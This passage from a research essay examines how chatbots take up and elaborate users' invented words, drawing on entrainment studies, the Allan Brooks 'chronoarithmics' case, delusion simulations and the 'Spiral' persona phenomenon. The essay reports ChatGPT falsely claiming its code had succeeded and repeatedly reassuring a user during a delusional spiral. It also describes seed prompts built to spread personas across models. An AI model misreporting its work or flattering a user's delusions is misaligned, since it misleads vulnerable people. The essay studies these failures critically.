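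Topic could still explain some of the result, because a model may stay closer to the subject than a person does. Eberstadt points out that the vocabulary analysis had no comparison with unrelated turns. The comparison with strangers that Wang and colleagues used for the naming game would help, as long as the strangers were discussing the same topic.

### Names, new words and newer models

Common nouns differ from private terms because a word like "market" appears many times in a model's training data, and the model has other words for it. Proper nouns are closer to private terms, since a speaker who mentions an aunt called Rosa has given the listener the only convenient name for her. Blevins and colleagues found that models trained as assistants repeated proper nouns from the previous turn significantly more than people did. The models' reuse of names also rose sharply for the most recent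 turn, so they were more likely to repeat a name the user had just mentioned than an earlier one. But a model can recognize "Rosa" as a person's name, while it has no similar guide to what a private term like "threading" refers to.

Another limit of WildChat is that Blevins's sample came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested newer models on recently coined Korean words. The models defined each word, first from the word alone and then with one sentence that used it. In another test, they chose the word missing from a sentence from four options. For words that appeared after its training data ended, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a correct definition 11% of the time from the word alone and 42% with a sentence, and chose the correct missing word 86% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 20%, 42% and 100%, though probably on few words, since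 its training data run to February 2026.

These models could therefore often identify where a new word belonged without being able to define it correctly. Choosing the right option from four is easier than writing a definition, so some gap is expected. Still, a chatbot could plausibly use "threading" in all the right places after a single message from the user, while its representation of the word's meaning remained vague.

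Kim and colleagues also had four copies of a model spend 12 rounds discussing something that had no name, without telling them to invent one. They then asked each copy separately whether a name had emerged. At least two copies agreed on a name in 100% of discussions with GPT-5.6, 96% with Claude Sonnet 5, and 20% with GPT-4o. Newer models seem more likely to settle on new names, at least with copies of themselves.

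Whether a model uses an invented name also depends on whether it already has a name for the object. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, showed five models pictures of objects with made-up labels, then asked them to caption altered versions. The models used the labels least for familiar objects, such as an ordinary chair labelled "blomwich", and most for objects that resembled nothing in the real world. The models also accepted the labels for altered objects that people would no longer call by that name.

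"Threading" falls somewhere between the two. The ordinary word "coincidence" is available, but it leaves out the connection that the user feels. A chatbot can avoid the private term by saying "these coincidences". If it instead treats threading as a new kind of experience, it has no other name for it and may apply the word more widely than she would.

None of these tests measures how often a chatbot reuses a user's coined word in an ordinary chat. The results for names and for unfamiliar objects suggest that it would do so often.

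### Why models repeat what they read

The most obvious reason chatbots repeat a user's word is that it is usually the clearest one. An answer to a question about threading would read oddly if it never mentioned threading. Language models also learn from documents, and an article that introduces a term in its first paragraph normally uses it throughout. Blevins and colleagues suggest that this training, rather than any social motive, makes models match the style of the preceding text.

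Researchers have traced some of the repetition to particular parts of the models. A language model contains many attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues described one type, the induction head, which continues earlier patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a nonsense example. If "Category 40 ids node struction" appears in the text and "Category 40 ids node" appears later, the model will predict "struction".

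Copying of this kind would help a model repeat an invented word. A model reads a word like "blomwich" in several pieces, and nothing in its training text would lead it from the first piece to the second. Once the model has produced the first piece, an induction head can copy the rest from the earlier occurrence. This copying would not explain why the model began the word.

Niu and colleagues describe a more general effect that needs no such cue, which they call contextual entrainment. A model gives a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in its context, even if the token is irrelevant. In one test, placing the random word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes made "Promotion" more likely as the answer. Niu and colleagues say they do not mean the name to imply a connection with lexical entrainment.

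The irrelevant words could become ten to 100 times as likely, but they often remained unlikely because they typically started with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. For example, a word that rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 will still almost never appear. Contextual entrainment should matter more for a word that already fits the sentence, as "threading" does when the user has just asked about it.

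False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. After reading that Japan is in Africa, models raised the probability of "Africa" as the continent of Greece by more than they raised the probability of "Asia" after reading that Japan is in Asia. When Niu and colleagues switched off a small set of attention heads, the effect largely disappeared, which is good evidence that those heads help to produce it. However, the researchers tested only GPT-2 and a few small Llama models.

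*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) extended the work to 26 models and whole sentences. A sentence in the context became more likely as a reply even if it was false. In one family of models, including an opinion in the context made each of its tokens about 50 times as likely on average in the smallest model and about 28 times as likely in the largest. The larger models were also more likely to raise the probability of different sentences on a related topic. If this holds for chatbots, a larger model may repeat a user's phrase somewhat less and produce more related sentences.

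Models also pick up a word's associations, an effect known as semantic leakage. Augustin and colleagues describe an example from research by Hila Gonen and colleagues, who asked GPT-4o to complete a statement about the job of a man who likes yellow. The model answered that he was a school bus driver. A child's name, such as Coral or Melody, also influenced the content of stories about the child. A private term made from an ordinary word could carry that word's associations in the same way. "Threading" might lead a chatbot to write about weaving, tangles or a tapestry, and the user could mistake these for insights into her coincidences.

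### What training as an assistant changes

Companies start with a pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text. They turn it into an assistant through instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and good answers, and usually also train it on people's ratings of its replies. People may like to hear their own words, and Jones and colleagues raise the possibility that human feedback pushes models towards users' expressions. If so, uptake and sycophancy would have a common cause and would be hard to tell apart.

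The comparisons between pretrained and tuned models only partly support this idea. In Blevins and colleagues' dialogues, pretrained models generally adapted more than tuned ones, and a larger share of their words came from the previous turn. Tuned models brought in more new words, perhaps because their training rewards new information. However, tuned models repeated more proper nouns.

Eberstadt found a similar complication in grammar. The study broke sentences down into rules, such as a noun phrase made of an article and a noun, and checked which rules a reply shared with the previous turn. Tuned models shared more rules than pretrained ones, but their replies contained more grammatical material overall, so they also shared more with turns from unrelated conversations. Among replies with equally varied grammar, a tuned model's odds of reusing a given rule were about 40% lower than a pretrained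 model's. Tuning increased vocabulary similarity in four pairs of models and reduced it in the other four.

Liu and Chu asked models factual questions after showing them a false answer, such as the statement that Tokyo is part of France. The accuracy of the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 fell from 79% to 22%, while that of the tuned version fell only to 55%. Yet tuning barely changed how much more likely a sentence became after the model had read it. Tuned models seem just as prone to repeating the context, but better at answering correctly despite it.

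On this evidence, an assistant tends to keep a user's names for things while adding more of its own material around them. The phrase "your threading pattern" is an example of this form, though the experiments used ordinary names and short replies. They also do not separate the effect of training on people's ratings from the effect of other training.

### Whether users pick up the model's words

Users in WildChat repeated ChatGPT's nouns about as readily as people repeat each other's. This fits the older database experiments, in which people adopted a system's terms even when their own terms had worked. Blevins suggests that once a chatbot writes fluently enough, people follow their ordinary habits of conversation. The score may understate how much users pick up, because their messages are so short.

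Users' wording seems to change slowly in some respects. Chen and colleagues found that users' pronouns moved towards GPT-4o's over ten turns, mainly in how often they wrote "I" and "you". The effect was small, and only about half of the conversations became more alike overall. People on the telephone also say "I" less as a conversation goes on, so part of the change may have nothing to do with the chatbot. Articles, prepositions and conjunctions did not shift in this way.

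Users also stay fairly independent of the model. In *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026), people wrote stories with a model, and each of their contributions was slightly closer in meaning to their own previous one than to what the model had just written. A storyteller with a plot in mind has a reason to stick to it, but someone asking a chatbot what the coincidences in her life mean may have no similar reason to stick to her own ideas.

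A model's words enter a person's language more directly through editing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared essays that people had revised themselves with models' revisions of the same drafts. The writers kept most of their original vocabulary. The models replaced much more of it, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini changed nearly three times as much as the writers did. Editing also limits how far chatbots take up users' words, since the same kind of model that repeats a user's noun in a chat may remove it when asked to improve a paragraph. A chatbot polishing a user's diary might replace "threading" with "synchronicity", a more established word associated with a theory.

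Chatbot vocabulary seems to have spread across whole fields of writing. Chen and colleagues cite estimates that language models had altered up to 17.5% of computer science abstracts by early 2024, and that some words the models use especially often, such as "delves", became up to 28 times as common as expected in biomedical abstracts. These figures cannot show that people have adopted the words, because a scientist can paste in a chatbot's sentence without ever using "delves" in their own writing.

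Speech is a better test, although a speaker may be reading from a script that a chatbot helped to write. Chen and colleagues also cite a study with causal evidence that using language models changes how people speak. Even so, a speaker could have learned "delves" from anyone. None of this research tracks phrases that a chatbot has built from a user's own term. The user might adopt "threading pattern" more easily than "delves" because half of the phrase was already hers.

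## How a term grows into a system of ideas over a long conversation

A chatbot that only repeats "threading" adds nothing to the word. Elaboration begins when it says what threading is. In the invented example, the user has described a few coincidences, and the chatbot might reply that threading happens when events with a hidden theme cluster together, although she never mentioned a hidden theme. Next, the chatbot and user might distinguish "strong threads" from "loose threads" and add a related term, "tangling", for weeks when nothing fits. A week without coincidences, which would earlier have counted against threading, can then be explained as tangling.

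After a while, neither the user nor the chatbot asks whether threading happens, and they discuss only what it means. If she asks why her threading has stopped, the chatbot can suggest reasons, just as it would if she asked why her car had stopped. Finally, stored memory or pasted text carries the word into a new conversation, where its definition and parts may appear without her early doubts.

Real conversations can skip some of these stages or stop at any point. Journalists have examined the conversations of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, in unusual detail, and these seem to have gone through every stage.

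### Who coined "chronoarithmics"

In May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. Within days he was working on what he took to be a new kind of mathematics, and he did not fully give up the idea for about three weeks. Fortune (2025) reports that he had no history of mental illness. The New York Times obtained his complete chat history, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints the newspaper's analysis of it. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

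The original idea came from the user, who remarked that current methods seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world". ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), the fullest account of the case, he then wondered whether all numbers might change over time and acquire new properties. ChatGPT soon asked whether he wanted to name the theory.

Accounts differ on who named the theory. Milton writes that the chatbot "dubbed" it chronoarithmics, and DT Next also attributes the name to the chatbot. Futurism reports that "temporal math" was already taken, so Brooks asked for help finding another name, and he and the chatbot settled on "chronoarithmics", partly because it "hints at the core idea of numbers interacting with time". Most likely, ChatGPT suggested the word for Brooks's idea and he accepted it, which would fit all three accounts.

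After that, Brooks and ChatGPT each adopted the other's wording. Brooks used the name in messages to strangers. He once mistyped it as "chromoarithmics", and Futurism reports that ChatGPT switched to the new spelling without comment. "Chrono" means time and "chromo" means colour, so the misspelling removed the reason for choosing the name. A human collaborator might have ignored the mistake, but probably wouldn't have adopted it.

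### How its meaning grew

Milton's account makes it possible to date the main additions to the theory.

| Date in May 2025 | What the theory now covered |
|---|---|
| 6 | Numbers that change over time |
| By 8 | A puzzle about packing a knapsack, and a framework worth patenting |
| By 15 | Breaking encryption, with a system called "ChronoCrack" |
| By 18 | Neuroscience, dolphin communication and an artificial mind equal to a human one |
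| About 24 | Decoding radio signals from space |

The first step is reasonable. The goal of the knapsack puzzle is to choose which items to pack to get the most value, and someone could study a version in which the values change over time. The step to encryption has no obvious justification. But once "chronoarithmics" was the name of a framework, applying it to cryptography sounded like a normal next task, and the chatbot could always produce text that seemed to do so.

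The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the work for the Times, said it blurred "precise technical math terminology with more informal interpretations of the same words". The maze players in Garrod and Anderson's experiment also gave ordinary words special senses, but a player who misunderstood "row" would soon find out by moving. Code could have provided a similar check for Brooks. ChatGPT wrote real programs at first, but when they made little progress, it reported successes that had not happened. Brooks had no training in computer science and could not tell that these reports were false.

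In a message to cryptography experts, Brooks described "ChronoCrack" as a system he had built within chronoarithmics, and said it had broken encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A reader who asks whether ChronoCrack works has already accepted chronoarithmics, so the second term can protect the first from scrutiny.

Brooks did ask ChatGPT for a reality check on the theory itself more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. When his brother said Brooks was having delusions of grandeur, the chatbot offered to help write a simple "translation" of the story for the brother. By then the theory had moved so far from ordinary language that Brooks needed a translation to explain it to his family.

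These accounts are limited evidence. The Times journalists read hundreds of the transcript's more than 3,000 pages and used AI to search and summarise it. Milton's subject is suing OpenAI. Neither account reports how often each party used the word or who introduced each related idea. Brooks was also sleeping badly and using cannabis. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. The case shows that a term's meaning can grow enormously in three weeks, but the theory might have grown just as much under a plainer name such as "Allan's idea".

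### Narrative debt

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, compares chatbots to improvising actors, who build on what has already happened in the scene. By the time Brooks's theory was supposedly transforming mathematics, a suggestion that he get some sleep would not have fit the story.

The Times tested this by giving parts of the conversation to two other models, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asking each for the next reply. Both continued much as ChatGPT had, although they had fewer than 20 earlier messages as context. Yet when Brooks described his discovery to Gemini in a new chat, it put the chance that it was real at close to 0%. DT Next attributes the difference to starting a new chat. Milton's account suggests that wording also mattered. In an earlier exchange, Gemini had told Brooks that he would be a modern-day Einstein if chronoarithmics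 were viable. The second time, he asked more neutrally how likely such a framework was to be wrong.

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to study how a delusional story affects chatbots' replies. A model created 30 fictional people from 40 real cases, and another model played each person in 16-turn conversations with six chatbots. In one version, the person became increasingly distressed and finally talked about self-harm, suicide or hurting someone else. In the matching version, the distress followed the same course, but the person also held a delusion, such as that the chatbot was conscious or that God had given them a mission. Varying the pacing and the chatbots' instructions brought the total to 4,200 conversations. A further model scored whether each reply went along with the delusion and whether it urged the user to seek help.

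Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 went along with the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. The largest open model, Llama 3.3 70B, did so in 41%, and three smaller open models did so in 53% to 61%. At the crisis stage, one of the smaller models, OLMo-3-7B, urged people to seek help in 37.2% of its replies when there was no delusion, but in only 8.3% when there was. The models could still detect the distress when asked to rate it, giving the highest rating to at least 88% of the crisis turns both with and without the delusion.

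To explain this gap, Aquilina and colleagues propose "narrative debt", the idea that each time a chatbot leaves a delusional premise unchallenged, it becomes less likely to break with the story later, even in a crisis. In 50 matched pairs of conversations, they counted how many consecutive replies had accepted the user's premises before each crisis turn. Longer runs were associated with fewer recommendations to seek help in the delusional conversations (a correlation of −0.44) and slightly more in the others (+0.26). After at least four consecutive accepting replies, the chatbots urged people to seek help 24% of the time in the delusional conversations and 60% of the time in the others.

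Runs of emotional reassurance were also associated with fewer recommendations, but to about the same degree in both versions, so sympathy does not seem to explain the difference.

The debt is less certain than these numbers might suggest, because the correlation combines replies from six very different models. OLMo-3-7B often accepted delusional premises and rarely intervened, while Claude Haiku did the opposite. Pooling their replies will link long runs of acceptance with few interventions even if no reply affects the next. A better test would be to take a single conversation, edit the early replies so that they either accept or challenge the premise, and have the same model answer the same final message. Aquilina and colleagues describe the mechanism as a hypothesis.

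The study also measured accepted premises rather than shared words, but one of its conversations shows how the two can combine. A simulated student said they had stopped going to the dining hall and were avoiding people. The chatbot, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, wrote that this was not isolation but "intention", which made a reason for concern sound like a strength. When the student later described self-injury, the chatbot called it a "boundary", and three turns later the student talked about needing to feel "the boundary". Because the student was also a language model, its uptake of "boundary" is weak evidence of what a person would do.

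If narrative debt is real, a chatbot that has written "your threading pattern" ten times should be less likely to mention chance than one that has just encountered the term. Longer contexts can also change a model's behaviour in other ways, so a test would have to separate those effects from this one.

### Carrying a term into a new conversation

Brooks's conversations took place soon after OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's ability to draw on past chats. Sources date the change to February or April 2025. As Toner says in the Times analysis, "when you start a fresh chat, it's actually not fresh." Reports of delusional conversations seemed to increase at about the same time, but other changes to ChatGPT that spring could also explain the increase.

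An experiment by Aquilina and colleagues gives a rough idea of what a stored summary might do. Before each reply, the model summarised the conversation, and the summary became part of its instructions. Across the four open models, this reduced the odds of a recommendation to seek help by about 39%. The chatbots also seemed to confirm delusions more often, although only one of the two scoring models found a statistically reliable increase. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that writing the summary rehearses the delusion. The summaries covered only the current conversation, so the experiment did not test memory between chats.

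Users also copy terms from one chatbot to another. On the day his belief collapsed, Brooks spent half an hour pasting ChatGPT's messages into Gemini and Gemini's into ChatGPT. In his case this helped, because Gemini kept rejecting ChatGPT's claims.

Some users do this to preserve a chatbot character, or persona. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes two kinds of text they share online. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out a certain kind of persona in a new chat. "Spores" collect information about one persona so that it can continue in another chat or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and they produced roughly the expected kind of persona about half the time. A user who saved a description of threading this way could give a new chatbot the whole system at once. The new chatbot could not distinguish the parts that began as her guesses from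 those that came from another chatbot.

### Strangers with the same vocabulary

Lopez found these texts while looking through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, to see what chatbots were doing with users who seemed to be losing touch with reality. Psychosis was the exception; more often, users said their chatbot had "awakened" as a persona with its own name and interests, and they posted its writing.

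These personas used strikingly similar language, though each was supposed to be unique. Many wrote about "the Spiral", a symbol that could stand for consciousness, growth or unity among AIs, and used "recursion" to mean roughly the same thing. They called an AI's self-awareness "the Flame" and might call a user a "Flamebearer". Many also wrote in glyphs, which were strings of emojis and other signs, especially alchemical symbols.

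Lopez found almost no cases like this before January 2025, then a sharp rise at the beginning of April. The vast majority seemed to start with GPT-4o. Lopez considers an update on 27 March a more likely cause of the rise than ChatGPT's expanded memory, which some users credited. Lopez dates the memory update to 10 April, after the rise had begun.

To see whether the glyphs meant anything, Lopez gave one message to several models, saying only that it was intended for an AI. Most translations shared a few themes, such as that the mind and heart should not be bound, but they differed on much of the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a long reflection on the soul. Kimi K2's translation was about protecting human imagination while machines help people think. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that it saw no meaning in the message, which Lopez took to be a lie. Lopez's summary of the common themes consists largely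 of phrases such as "something about awareness", and Lopez concludes that the message conveyed something, but with poor fidelity.

Even this loose agreement does not require a shared code. A broken chain suggests freedom to almost anyone, and a model trained on the internet has learned from many examples of people using emojis this way. Lopez could have tested this by scrambling the symbols, or by asking people who had never seen such messages to interpret them. If their answers were just as similar, the agreement would come from the symbols' familiar meanings.

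The wider survey has a similar problem, because Lopez had no list of chatbot users from which to draw a representative sample and could see only people who posted publicly. Lopez also identified cases partly by their vocabulary, calling the alchemical triangles a good sign that such a persona is present. A search that relies on such signs will find personas that look alike. The survey therefore cannot show how common these personas are. Lopez lists heavy cannabis use and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but without a comparison group, the survey cannot show whether they predict anything.

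The users could also have learned the words from each other. They posted in the same forums, and in the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with a seed from elsewhere. But the sudden rise in April, mostly with one model, suggests that something about that model had changed. Lopez also questions how far this is a shared belief system rather than a set of similar themes. A few personas opposed the Spiral, apparently because their users did.

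### When models talk to each other

Experiments without users can show which habits come from the models. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, pairs of models debated subjects such as school uniforms and the death penalty for 20 turns. As their vocabulary narrowed, the wording of their turns overlapped more. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more shared words in the same order, the overlap rose to between 0.67 and 0.85 for GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, but only from about 0.13 to 0.2 for Grok and Claude.

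Whatever the topic, copies of the same model tended to settle into a recognisable style, which the study calls an attractor. In one debate between Claude models about New Year's resolutions, the late messages included "Stillness shared" and "A moment of quiet appreciation". The study also cites an earlier finding by Anthropic that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude towards communication in symbols. Lopez considers this the same phenomenon as the Spiral. Whether or not that is right, models can evidently produce mystical language without a mystically inclined user.

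When different models debated, style could pass from one to the other. The researchers represented each final message as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. Each model's baseline was the point it reached when talking to a copy of itself, and the researchers measured how far it moved from there towards its partner's baseline. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way on average, but Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Claude Haiku kept shifting from the topic to how the conversation was going, and Gemini began doing the same. Other models picked up its use of bold type.

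The direction of influence depended on the pair of models and the feature, since a Qwen model made Gemini more appreciative. Models that shared a style did not necessarily share opinions, and some kept the positions they had been assigned. A person may be much harder to influence than GPT-4.1 nano, but someone who reads eleven words from a chatbot for every word they write, as Brooks did, is heavily exposed to its style.

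### The parasite analogy

Lopez compares the persona to a parasite and the user to its host. The persona encourages the user to post seeds and manifestos, these produce more personas, and the user may be worse off. Biological parasites do not need intentions to behave this way, and Lopez does not assume that personas have them.

A later post, *Persona Parasitology*, argues that the parasite is the pattern of information that spreads, and that the persona is more like a symptom of it. A friendly persona could therefore still be part of a harmful pattern. The post also lists several weaknesses in the analogy to parasites. For example, patterns of text can mix far more freely than biological lineages, and companies can retrain or withdraw the models that carry the patterns.

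One commenter on the post instead compares the personas to spiritual gurus. Vaguely spiritual writing makes up a good share of models' training data, and some readers find it highly engaging. A company that trained a model for engagement or approval could therefore unintentionally teach it to write that way. This explanation is simpler because it does not require the words to spread from user to user. But it is speculative, since the commenter offers no evidence about how OpenAI trained GPT-4o.

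The two accounts predict different things about vocabulary. If words like "Flamebearer" spread by copying, people who have never seen the posts should rarely encounter those words, and users should be able to carry them to new models. If the words come from training, they should turn up in the chats of people with no connection to these forums, and become rarer when a company changes the model. Lopez's evidence fits a mixture of the two, in which a model produced the words first and users then spread them.

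*Persona Parasitology* also predicts that distinct variants will develop, some suited to long private relationships and others to spreading on particular websites. Decorative features such as spirals are predicted to change more quickly than behaviours such as sharing seeds. According to the paper, if the personas still look much the same in late 2026, that will be evidence against strong selection.

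### Whose words they are

Much of the language that seems private to a user and a chatbot may therefore come from the model. Many strangers use the term "the Spiral," for example, though the loose glyph translations suggest that such language may not have a precise shared meaning.

If the chatbot in the invented example called the user's threading "recursive", she might take this as a new insight into her coincidences, when the model could be attaching its stock vocabulary to her word. Brooks's conversations may contain a similar mixture. Milton notes that Brooks and ChatGPT often used terms such as "resonance" and "emergence", and that the chatbot announced an "age of emergence". Lopez's users also said that their personas had "emerged". One shared word is weak evidence that the vocabulary came from the model, but these users were mostly talking to ChatGPT in the same few months.

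Even "chronoarithmics" may be less distinctive than it looks, since it joins a Greek root for time to a word for working with numbers. Researchers could ask the same version of ChatGPT, in a hundred separate chats, to name a theory of numbers that change over time. If it often suggested "chronoarithmics", that would suggest the name came more from the model's tendencies than from Brooks.

A word's first appearance in a transcript does not always show where the word came from. A memory or a pasted seed prompt can put "recursion" in the context before the visible conversation begins, and a user who types the word first may have picked it up on Reddit.

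## How a shared word can strengthen a belief

Allan Brooks became surer of his theory as "chronoarithmics" took on more meaning, but his transcript cannot show whether the word helped convince him. Psychology experiments suggest six ways a word could do that. A name can affect which events people group together, make a habit look like a lasting trait, or be mistaken for an explanation. People also tend to remember things the way they described them to a receptive listener, to believe statements they have encountered before, and to like someone more when that person repeats their words.

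Most of the evidence comes from short experiments in which people sorted pictures, read about strangers or rated statements. None of these experiments were about delusions. Researchers have tested mirroring with a talking computer agent, but the main experiments on the other five did not involve a chatbot.

### Deciding what belongs together

People who share names for things tend to group those things alike. Markman and Makin (1998), in *Referential Communication and Category Acquisition*, had pairs build a small car or spaceship from plastic bricks, a task that was easier if they agreed on what to call each kind of brick. Pairs with shared names later sorted the bricks more alike than pairs who had not agreed on names, and more alike than people who had built alone. But partners who agree on names have usually also talked about the bricks, so the names may explain only part of the similarity.

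In *When the Words Don't Matter*, Suffill, Branigan and Pickering (2016) had 32 pairs sort 26 irregular triangles into two groups, over ten rounds, without speaking or gesturing. In five of the rounds, they also had to put a printed label, TEB or DUP, on each group. Partners agreed on about 18.4 triangles without the labels and 19.3 with them. The lowest possible score was 13, because the researchers matched the partners' groups in whichever way gave more agreement.

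The labels helped even when partners never saw each other's groups. Half of the participants said at least one label meant nothing to them, and partners gave the labels similar meanings in only three pairs. Suffill and colleagues conclude that the labels worked as anchors for sorting, whatever they meant.

Whether labels increase agreement also seems to depend on the purpose of the sorting. Suffill, Branigan and Pickering (2019), in *Novel Labels Increase Category Coherence, But Only When People Have the Goal*, asked 200 people to sort pictures of mountains in a way that made sense to them. Nonsense labels such as "rah" and "jib" made no difference to how much people agreed. Another 200 had to sort the mountains in a way that would also make sense to a partner. In this group, people with labels agreed on about 5.5 more of the 276 possible pairs of pictures than people without them.

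Even that small effect is hard to interpret. The labelled group in the second experiment scored 0.29 for agreement, the same as the unlabelled group in the first. Part of the gap between labelled and unlabelled groups arose because people without labels agreed less (0.27) when they had a partner in mind. *Mind Melds*, a later study by Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan, found that hearing a nonsense label with each shape led people to represent the shapes more categorically, although the labels added no information.

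The woman in the "threading" example wants the chatbot to understand her, so she is closer to the people who sorted with a partner in mind. Having the word might make her more consistent about which coincidences count. But these experiments measured agreement between people, not whether they formed beliefs about the triangles. A consistent category could even weaken her belief, because she could tally the coincidences that fit it and compare the total with chance. The sorters also had to place every picture in a group, whereas she can leave out the days when nothing happened.

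### From a habit to a trait

Gelman and Heyman (1999), in *Carrot-Eaters and Creature-Believers*, told 115 children aged five and seven about imaginary people such as Rose, who "eats a lot of carrots". Half the children also heard a noun for each person ("She is a carrot-eater"), and the other half heard a description ("She eats carrots whenever she can"). Children who heard the noun thought the habit would last longer and hold in more situations than the other children did. Foroni and Rothbart (2011) report that Walton and Banaji (2004) found similar results with college students.

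An invented noun has a less reliable effect on adults. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, wrote stories about people who behaved strangely because of "a tendency" to do so. In half of the stories, the tendency had a made-up name, "Depathapy". Readers rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the person was to have behaved that way five years earlier and to do so five years later. The average rating was 5.57 with the name and 5.55 without it.

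The name did make a difference in a second experiment, where the tendency was described as part of "a condition" (5.65 versus 5.27). But Aslanov, Sudorgina and Kotov (2022), in *The Explanatory Effect of a Label*, repeated the first experiment with 314 people in Russia and again found no reliable effect on how lasting the behaviour seemed. One possible reason is that "tendency" already suggests something lasting, so the name added little.

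"Threading" names something that happens, so it is not quite like "carrot-eater". A closer equivalent would be a chatbot calling the user "a threader", much as some of the chatbot personas that Lopez documented called their users "Flamebearers". If she came to see threading as part of who she is, she might expect it to return after a quiet month instead of concluding that it had never existed.

Gelman and Heyman, however, told the children that Rose ate carrots. The children did not have to decide whether this was true, and the noun changed only how permanent it seemed. They were also judging someone else. A person who hears a noun applied to her can compare it with a lifetime of evidence, although this may not help much if the noun is new and vague.

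### When a name passes for an explanation

In a play by Molière, a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to make people sleep. The examiners are delighted. Giffin and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary people would also be satisfied by a name that added nothing.

In one of the researchers' stories, Randy takes an expensive painting from his office after a colleague jokes that he should. Some readers learned that he did it because he had a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. Others learned that he had "Depathapy, a tendency to" do the same things. The name gave readers no real information, because the researchers had made it up and used it for four quite different kinds of behaviour. Readers rated how satisfying their explanation was on a scale from 1 to 7.

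| Experiment | With the name | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Giffin and colleagues, "tendency" | 4.40 | 3.40 |
| Giffin and colleagues, "condition" | 4.39 | 3.58 |
| Giffin and colleagues, cause stated in both versions | 4.08 | 3.74 |
| Aslanov and colleagues, rated at once | 4.97 | 4.32 |
| Aslanov and colleagues, rated a week later | 4.91 | 4.83 |

Giffin and colleagues argue that people take a name as a sign of a hidden cause. In their third experiment, both versions said outright that the condition had caused the behaviour, and the name made less difference. Aslanov and colleagues found no sign that the name made Russian readers more likely to believe in a common cause. They suggest instead that it made readers think of illness and the ideas they already had about it. A week later, many people had forgotten "Depathapy" but used words such as "disease" or "kleptomania" when they recalled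 the story.

After that week, the named explanation was no longer reliably more satisfying. Its rating was about the same as in the first experiment, but the unnamed explanation's rating was higher than it had been there. Other effects of the name lasted. Readers who had seen the name still gave higher ratings than those who hadn't when judging how likely other people with the same condition were to act like Randy (5.57 versus 4.02).

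Unlike "depathapy," her word "threading" does not sound like a diagnosis, so if Aslanov and colleagues are right, it should seem to explain less until somebody connects it to a respectable subject. A chatbot can do that in one sentence, for example by calling threading a heightened form of pattern recognition.

Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people and found that jargon made circular explanations more satisfying. One circular explanation of why some candy gives off light when crushed was that crushing the candy can result in visible light. Adding phrases such as "charged leptons collide" raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.68 points on average. Jargon did not have this effect on explanations that already gave the steps between cause and effect.

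Cruz and Lombrozo found that people noticed the gap in a circular explanation but assumed that the jargon filled it. Invented words, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis", had the same effect, even though readers could not have learned anything from them. After people tried to write their own explanation, their satisfaction with the jargon-filled explanation fell by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with the plain one rose slightly.

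On this evidence, "threading" should be most persuasive when the user has no other explanation for her coincidences. Saying that her friend phoned "because of threading" leaves the same gap as the statement about candy. But a name does not make people accept just any explanation. In *Tautological formal explanations*, people in Russia and Chile found a circular explanation more satisfying when it used a label than when it openly repeated itself, but they liked proper explanations better than either.

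### Whose word it is

A private term is at a disadvantage as an explanation because people prefer labels that others already use. Hemmatian and Sloman, in *Explaining without Information*, call such labels entrenched. In their experiments, people found explanations less comprehensive and less natural if the label was not in common use, even when the label only named the thing it was supposed to explain. The same was true when a group of experts had coined the label. In two of the four experiments, most participants could not report that common use had affected their judgement.

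Hemmatian (2020) describes a scenario from this line of work in which a psychiatrist sees a patient with symptoms she has never seen together. She asks two colleagues why the patient has them, and they answer, "Because she has favoniphobia." People rated such answers more highly when the label was entrenched. An entrenched label also led them to believe the symptoms had a common cause, even when they were a random collection.

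Hemmatian and Sloman think this happens because when a community uses a word for something, it often knows something about that thing. People still rely on that cue when the community knows nothing. Which community uses the word also matters. Molnar and Sloman (2025), in *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities*, found that American partisans rated circular explanations as more informative if either party used the label than if neither did. The partisans found the explanations more persuasive if their own party used the label.

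These results count against the idea that a word gains power by being private. "Threading" should seem to her a worse explanation of her coincidences than "synchronicity", which she can look up. The effect may therefore depend on how many people she thinks use the word. If she regards the chatbot as a mirror, she is the only one. If she thinks it has read most of what people have written, its easy use of "threading" could suggest to her that the word is already known. A user who finds "the Spiral" on a forum does have a community that uses the term, though its members may have got it from the same model.

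### Remembering what one told a partner

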